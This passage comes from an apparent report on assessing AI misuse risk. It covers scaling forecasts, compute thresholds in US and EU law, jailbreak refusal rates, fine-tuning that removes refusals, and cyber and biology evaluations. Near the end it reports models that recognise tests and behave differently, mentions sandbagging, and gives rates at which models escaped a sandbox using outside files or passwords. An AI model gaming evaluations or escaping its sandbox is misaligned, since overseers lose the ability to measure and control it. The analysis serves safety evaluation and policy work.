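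This explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists tasks on which performance jumped even when models received partial credit, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a second exam test by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance still began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures in small models, including word length and vocabulary, so the effect may not be limited to very large models.

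All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate for misuse. A program for breaking into a computer may be useless if one command is wrong, even if the other 19 are correct. The table then applies with steps in place of tokens, unless the user or the model can notice mistakes and try again. The user's chance of success could therefore jump without any abrupt change inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument can still help a developer, because success on individual steps could give a warning before anyone completes the whole attack, provided the developer knows what the steps are and tests enough of them. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on emergent tasks improved early, but said that this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

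### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Forecasts of specific scores have improved since 2022, at least for familiar tests. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, though performance on some individual problems did not follow the trend.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments of their own, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They kept the data mix and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fitted a simple curve to each of twelve standard tests:

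−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants specific to the test. The researchers fitted the curves to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used them to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and the largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics.

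That is accurate enough to help a developer plan a training run, but it is less useful for judging danger. None of the twelve tests measured misuse. The researchers also left out results less than 5 points above chance because these were too noisy. The method therefore cannot forecast an ability that all the small models lack, which is the case that worried Ganguli and colleagues. A 6.7-fold increase is also modest. If OpenAI trained every GPT-2 model on the same number of tokens, the largest took about 12 times as much compute as the smallest.

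Results for a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others. It trains a second model on records of many past training runs to predict how a score will develop. Across 66 tasks, this model's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. But the method uses scores from earlier in a model's training, so it helps most once a run is under way.

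Results from small models can also mislead because small models are hard to train well. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many different settings, such as how strongly each example adjusts the parameters. With 4 settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 settings, and became accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings may therefore blame a small model's size for poor results that came from poor training.

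Kaplan's and Hoffmann's advice conflicted partly because of an error of this kind. Lourie and colleagues cite research that traced the conflict to choices of method, such as how to count parameters and tune the settings, which distort results most in small models. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters. For about two years, developers followed Kaplan's advice and built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

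Loss might be a better basis for forecasting a model's abilities than size. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. A small model trained for a long time would then be as capable as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on practical tasks. It therefore aims only to predict how models will rank on a new task. A developer can use such a ranking to decide which model to examine first, but not to show that even the lowest-ranked model is harmless.

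Forecasters who rely on general trends have also failed to anticipate changes in method. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla had already reached 67.6 percent by March 2022, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and no more compute.

### What size still indicates

Size is still useful for comparing models of similar design, data and post-training from about the same period. OpenAI's four GPT-2 models met these conditions, so it was reasonable in 2019 to expect the largest to be the most capable. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute also works as a first filter across developers, because capability tends to rise with compute and a developer can estimate compute before training begins. They call compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and warn that some models trained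 with little of it could still be dangerous.

Even within one model family, the relationship between size and harm depends on the type of harm. Wei and colleagues cite research in which larger models were more likely to memorize their training data. Toxic language showed no such pattern when Hoffmann and colleagues compared 25,000 samples from Chinchilla with text from Gopher. The average toxicity scores were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, although Chinchilla was clearly the better model. The models generated these texts without prompts, so the scores are weak evidence of what a malicious user could obtain on purpose.

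A developer cannot work out a model's absolute level of danger from its size. The GPT-2 model that OpenAI held back as too risky had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the small InstructGPT that beat much larger models three years later was nearly the same size. To estimate what either could do for a fraudster, a developer would have to know how it was trained, what tools the fraudster could add and how many attempts he could make.

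## Training compute as a threshold in law

Despite these weaknesses, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written a measure of size, training compute, into their rules. Extra legal duties apply above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before release, a model has no users to count and often no test results, but a regulator can ask for the planned training compute. Heim and Koessler say this figure is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. A developer can make a model do badly on a particular test without making it less capable, but cutting the compute usually makes the model worse.

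Large training runs are also hard to hide. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 1,000 of them for a year at full speed, and a run of 10^26 would occupy 10,000. Companies that rent out processors could check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model or its training text. In 2024, renting the processors for the final run cost roughly $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small firms.

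Training compute is only loosely related to a model's risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect. In a simple chain where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. If all three were 0.8 (an invented figure), the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

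### The US order and the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, but the order did not prohibit the release of any model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations.

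As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP that year, so the federal duty ended at about the time it would have begun to apply to them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anyone who develops a model using more than that must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and lawmakers later amended, also combines a threshold of 10^26 operations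 with one of $500 million in revenue.

### The European threshold

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and attaches more duties to it. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

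Open weights do not exempt a model from these duties. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, Austria's regulator estimated the training compute of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The article puts the threshold for a broadly capable model to count as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP. Between the two thresholds, providers have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and complying with copyright law.

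A provider can contest the presumption, but under the Commission's guidelines it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and amount of training data, and the number of users. Under the Act, a model used by at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but it must wait six months and bring new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

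The number of people who use a model matters for harms that come from wide use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research center, gives bias as an example, because a biased model that millions of people use can do widespread harm even if it is not among the most capable.

The Commission's text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the figure of 10^25. Amendments that took effect that day postponed duties for certain high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among those priorities. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission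 had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

### Which way the threshold should move

In July 2024 a handful of models were above 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

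A compute threshold may need to rise or fall over time, depending on which models it is meant to cover. Heim and Koessler report that the compute of the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued for two years, a regulator who wanted to cover only the largest models would have to raise a threshold of 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. If better training methods also halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a regulator who wanted to cover every model with that ability would have to lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10^24, which is 64 times lower than the first regulator's.

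How the threshold should change over time depends on what the rule is for. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler take this as a reason to move the threshold as those models advance. The comparison matters less for misuse, because a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers keeps that ability when a better model appears. But the hospital's defenses may improve in the meantime, so even a rule about misuse need not lower its threshold as fast as training becomes more efficient.

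### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Because compute is a rough measure of risk, they would attach only fairly light duties to it, such as notification, testing and risk assessment. They would also let regulators require precautions such as stronger security, as long as developers could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary. They think most AI rules, including those on copyright, discrimination and crime, should not depend on compute.

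*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, distinguishes three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds first select models for scrutiny. Capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability, then trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a regulator might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. US aviation rules already set a risk threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing.

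In principle, a risk threshold is the best basis for a decision because it concerns the harm itself. But Koessler and her colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision, and would mainly use them to help choose the capability thresholds. They call compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" but still put it first because it is the only one of the three measures that is easy to obtain early.

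Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in such rules, compares compute thresholds unfavorably with those for low birth weight and aircraft collisions, where the measure has a clear relationship to harm. That comparison would be fair if lawmakers used compute to decide whether a model may be released, but the US order did not do so and the EU's threshold does not either.

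If only models above a compute threshold are tested, missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than flagging a safe one, because testing can correct only the second mistake. Suppose the threshold catches 80 percent of dangerous models and the tests recognize 90 percent of those. Together they find 72 percent of the dangerous models, and perfect tests would raise this only to 80 percent.

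### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research laboratory at the time, argues that no government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number. Some known problems, such as models revealing private information from their training data, appear in models trained with far less compute. She also thinks that researchers can't predict which abilities will appear at which scale well enough for anyone to choose the number well.

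Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters, and she finds that such cases have become more common on a public leaderboard. This is strong evidence against judging models by their parameter count, but weaker evidence against the laws, whose thresholds are based on compute. Better data and post-training also weaken the link between compute and ability, however.

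Hooker also objects that the laws do not specify exactly what compute developers must count. Recital 111, an introductory passage of the EU Act, suggests including the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating training text with another model. In the earlier distillation example, this would make the total 17 times as large as the student model's training run alone. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would otherwise have to keep updating the total.

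Neither method counts the computation people use to run a finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough of this computation could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, because a model of GPT-4's level may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. Counting this computation toward the legal threshold would also be awkward, since the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

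Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would adjust automatically, but the number of models covered would depend on how many small ones are released. A rule for the top 5 percent would cover ten models if developers released 200, and 20 if they released another 200 tiny ones, although none of the larger models had changed. Developers would also find it hard to know before training whether a model would be covered. The index might track danger better, but the regulator would have to wait for the test results that go into it.

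### Regulating the developer

A law could instead apply to companies above a certain revenue or research budget, regardless of which models they train. These companies would have to show how they test their models, protect the weights and respond to incidents. Training a capable model with less compute would not exempt them, and lawmakers would not have to revise the rule whenever training methods changed.

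Revenue is an even poorer guide to a model's danger than compute, because a start-up with few customers could publish the weights of a dangerous model and a large company might train only harmless ones. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, which spares small companies but misses dangerous models from developers that fall below either one.

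### Two test cases

Suppose a scammer downloads Llama 3 8B and fine-tunes it to write fraudulent messages, while a large company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that turns out to have no unusual dangerous ability.

| Rule | Small model fine-tuned for fraud | Very large model with no unusual dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| US order, 10^26 (revoked) | No duties | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Basic duties for the original developer | Full duties unless the company rebuts the presumption |
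| California, 10^26 plus a revenue test | No duties | Public report, plus a safety plan if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Developer's revenue alone | Duties for the original developer if it is large, none for the swindler | Duties if the company is large |

Llama 3 8B was trained with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the EU threshold, and fine-tuning adds too little compute to change that. But fine-tuning may improve the model's abilities far more than the added compute suggests. At the top of the range that Heim and Koessler cite for post-training, the improved model would be as capable as one trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. They reply that large models benefit from the same methods, so the small model doesn't catch up. Even so, a small model may be enough for a swindler if it can fool his victims.

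Lowering the threshold enough to cover this model would do little good. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, its training run would cost about $500,000, so the rule would also cover many start-ups and universities. The swindler would not notify anyone anyway. The Commission's power to designate smaller models probably wouldn't help either, because skill at writing fraudulent emails is not equivalent to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

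Lawmakers can tolerate this miss if something else deals with the fraud. Banks and email providers already try to stop it, and the police can prosecute it whatever software the swindler used. The same error would be much harder to accept if a small model helped someone make a biological weapon, because prosecution would come too late. The US order set a lower threshold for biological models to try to catch such cases, but Heim and Koessler doubt that it would work for specialized biological tools. Training these tools takes about a hundredth as much compute as training general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of their data.

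The very large model is a false alarm, and the US order would have required little more of the company than some paperwork and disclosing its test results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registration duties of this kind have little downside, whereas rules that block deployment need a careful comparison of costs and benefits. The EU's duties are more burdensome, and the company may struggle to escape them. If its model matches the best in general ability, the absence of any unusual dangerous skill may not be enough to rebut the presumption. A few such errors are acceptable if they help regulators find the dangerous models early, but if most of the 165 models forecast for 2028 were false alarms, regulators might have too little time to examine the others.

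## Testing a model for misuse before release

A compute threshold only identifies which models to test. The tests have to show what a malicious user could do with each one. OpenAI judged GPT-2's misuse risk in 2019 using sample texts, surveys of readers, detectors, and what its staff saw on public forums. Developers of the most capable models now test them mainly for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. They publish many of the results in documents called system cards.

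### From a threat to a decision

Developers' procedures differ in detail but generally follow the same steps:

1. Choose a threat. The developer decides which harms are severe enough to test for and who might cause them, for example a person with little training who wants to make a known biological weapon.
2. Turn the threat into tasks that someone can score. Nobody can try out the crime itself, so developers test parts of it or harmless substitutes. For hacking, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.
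3. Test a version of the model that does not refuse, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task.
4. Add what an attacker could add, such as a web browser, software that runs the model's code, repeated attempts or fine-tuning.
5. Compare the results with the developer's capability thresholds.
6. Test the safeguards by having people and programs try to get around them.
7. Decide whether to release the model, and to whom.

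*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the third step matters. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the researchers trained it further, partly to stop it refusing, it scored higher than human experts.

Testing a model with its refusals removed measures its ability, but the safeguards determine how much of that ability a customer can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model that the company released in November 2026 under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply to use it. When Fable's filters block a request in these fields, a different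 Anthropic model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Any test of the underlying model gives the same result for both products, but a hacker could do much more with Mythos.

The sixth step matters much less for models with open weights. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on dangerous requests close to zero with a modest amount of extra training, and the model did about as well as before on other tests.

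### Confirming that an ability is present

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

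OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen test material during training and remembered the answers, a problem called contamination. So it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and generated far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have memorized them from published reports.

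Security experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In one attack, opening a web page was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer.

A successful attack is the strongest evidence that a test can give. One attack that works on a real browser shows that the model can produce one, with no need for a large sample or a survey. OpenAI's conclusion goes a little further, because its definition covers "many" systems and the announcement describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system. How far the result extends to the software of a bank or a power station is a matter of judgment. OpenAI also ran these tests itself and had not yet published the system card.

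OpenAI's results for the safeguards are harder to interpret. Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defenses, including programs that watch for misuse across conversations and stricter limits on suspicious accounts. The refusal rate measures only one layer of protection, and OpenAI published no figure for how often an attacker gets past all the layers together. The company judged the safeguards sufficient for release but initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit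 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate work.

Governments also run some tests. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic did not release to the public. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had the model attack a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

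Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that it could do so but gives only a rough idea of how often. The 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from 7 to 65 percent. An attacker who gets a single chance would care a great deal where in this range the true rate lies, but one who can try repeatedly without being noticed may not.

A test is saturated once several models score close to 100 percent, because it can no longer show which of them is more capable. The AI Security Institute says that ranges without defenses will soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models, and it plans to build ranges with active monitoring and a response to intrusions. Saturation causes developers the most difficulty when the threshold lies above anything the test can measure. OpenAI could not have used perfect scores on ExploitBench to distinguish a Critical model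 from a slightly weaker one, so it had to rely on new tasks and expert judgment.

### What a failed test leaves open

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw the ability out. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and testers do it with better instructions, tools, fine-tuning and more attempts. A failure shows only that the model could not do the task with the elicitation the testers used, and an attacker may put in more effort.

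Mythos Preview failed the institute's second range, a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office computers it had to get through to reach the industrial controls, so the test revealed little about whether it could have attacked the controls. The institute had also limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at that limit, and the testers expected it to improve further with more tokens.

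Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's May report that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The newer version also finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three, though that rise could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had changed the model in the meantime, so the Cooling Tower result doesn't prove that the April version could have succeeded with more effort. But a developer who had taken April's failure as reassurance about the model's next version would have been wrong within weeks.

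Rapid progress makes all such failures go out of date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. The first rate implies a 2.8-fold increase in a year, and the second a nearly sixfold increase. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though the institute did not know whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

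### A worst-case test of open weights

Because nobody can take back published weights, OpenAI tried to find out before releasing gpt-oss how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. It asked whether someone could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

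High is the level below Critical in OpenAI's rules. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had expertise in training, suitable data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role themselves, using OpenAI's training software. One stage of training removed the refusals. Further training aimed to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as capable as possible when using a web browser in the biology tests and a command line in the hacking tests. They did not publish the resulting weights.

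They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss.

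The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and all the models failed every simulated network unless the researchers gave them hints. Many failures had causes unrelated to security, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them at least once. That might be practical for someone searching privately for flaws in published code, but an intruder who made hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably be noticed.

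OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High even after this training, and the company released it. The study is a much better basis for that decision than a test of refusals would have been. However, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three Chinese models, so they may have underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated the most that gpt-oss itself could do, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A comparison with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data in the same way, suggested that the filtering had little effect, so restoring the texts might not have helped an attacker much.

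Wallace and colleagues also warn that baselines can shift, so a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any single large step. They expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Harmful outputs too rare to appear in a test

Even a thorough test contains far fewer requests than a popular model receives. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 dangerous requests and the model never gives a harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is

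(1 − p)^1000

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a billion similar requests would produce 3 million harmful answers. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a run without failures is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials.

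Anthropic researchers and colleagues elsewhere have found a way to get more information from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary. A prompt that produced a refusal once may produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and estimate it for each prompt in the test, instead of just recording whether a single answer was harmful. They then look at the most dangerous prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

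−ln Q(n) = C / n^k

where C and k are positive constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. As n grows, the right side shrinks and Q(n) rises, because a larger collection of prompts is likely to contain a more effective one.

In an invented example, the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the logarithm of the probability by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each, would probably have seen no harmful answers.

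To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of the prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

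A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a prompt forecast to succeed once in 1,000 tries might succeed once in 100. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, because checking every possible wording would have taken too much computation. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. They correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

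In practice, the method also has to extrapolate much further than Jones and colleagues tested. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They assumed that real users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt theirs to the model. The forecasts are therefore more useful for predicting accidental discoveries among ordinary requests than for predicting the success of a determined group that keeps refining a jailbreak.

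Many weak prompts can also add up to a serious risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63 percent. How much this matters depends on the misuse. A scammer gains almost nothing from one good email in 100,000, but a single correct set of instructions for a weapon could do great damage if the recipient could recognize that it was correct.

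### Models that recognize a test

A large sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. It also reports that Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

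The effect of a model recognizing a test depends on what the test measures. If Astra writes a working attack on a browser, it has the ability whether or not it recognized the test. But a refusal rate measured in a test is used to predict behavior in real use, and a model that suspects a test may refuse more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and 90 percent when it does not. If it suspects 80 percent of test requests but only 5 percent of real ones, it will comply with 2.8 percent of dangerous requests in the test and 9.6 percent in real use. The test would underestimate the rate of compliance by a factor of more than three. Tests of ability can also mislead if a model deliberately does badly on them, which is known as sandbagging.

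Anthropic tested whether its models would break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, by running more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened one. The model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 may be better at following restrictions, but it was also quicker to suspect a test, and Anthropic cannot tell from the rates alone how much each contributed. The company therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of the model's behavior in the company's own work, outside testers, and research into the model's internal workings. Records of real work are particularly useful because the model has less reason to think the situation was staged.

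### From test scores to harm

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but drew no conclusion about whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In biology, real use differs from a test partly because it involves manual work. A model can explain how to keep cells alive in a dish, but somebody has to do it without contaminating them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among others, that few studies have examined whether models with high scores on biology benchmarks help people in a laboratory. The paper reports the largest public trial to test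 this.

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus that makes cells glow green. Participants received a goal for each task and access to a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

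Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. This difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered people, but the trial was also too small to rule out that they helped considerably. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of producing a significant result if the models doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

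After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 1,000 novices attempted that sequence and 66 would have succeeded without AI, access would add about 21 successes, but the data are compatible with anything from 20 fewer to 89 more. This wide range makes it hard for a developer to decide whether the uplift is acceptable, and the developer would also have to estimate how many people would try.

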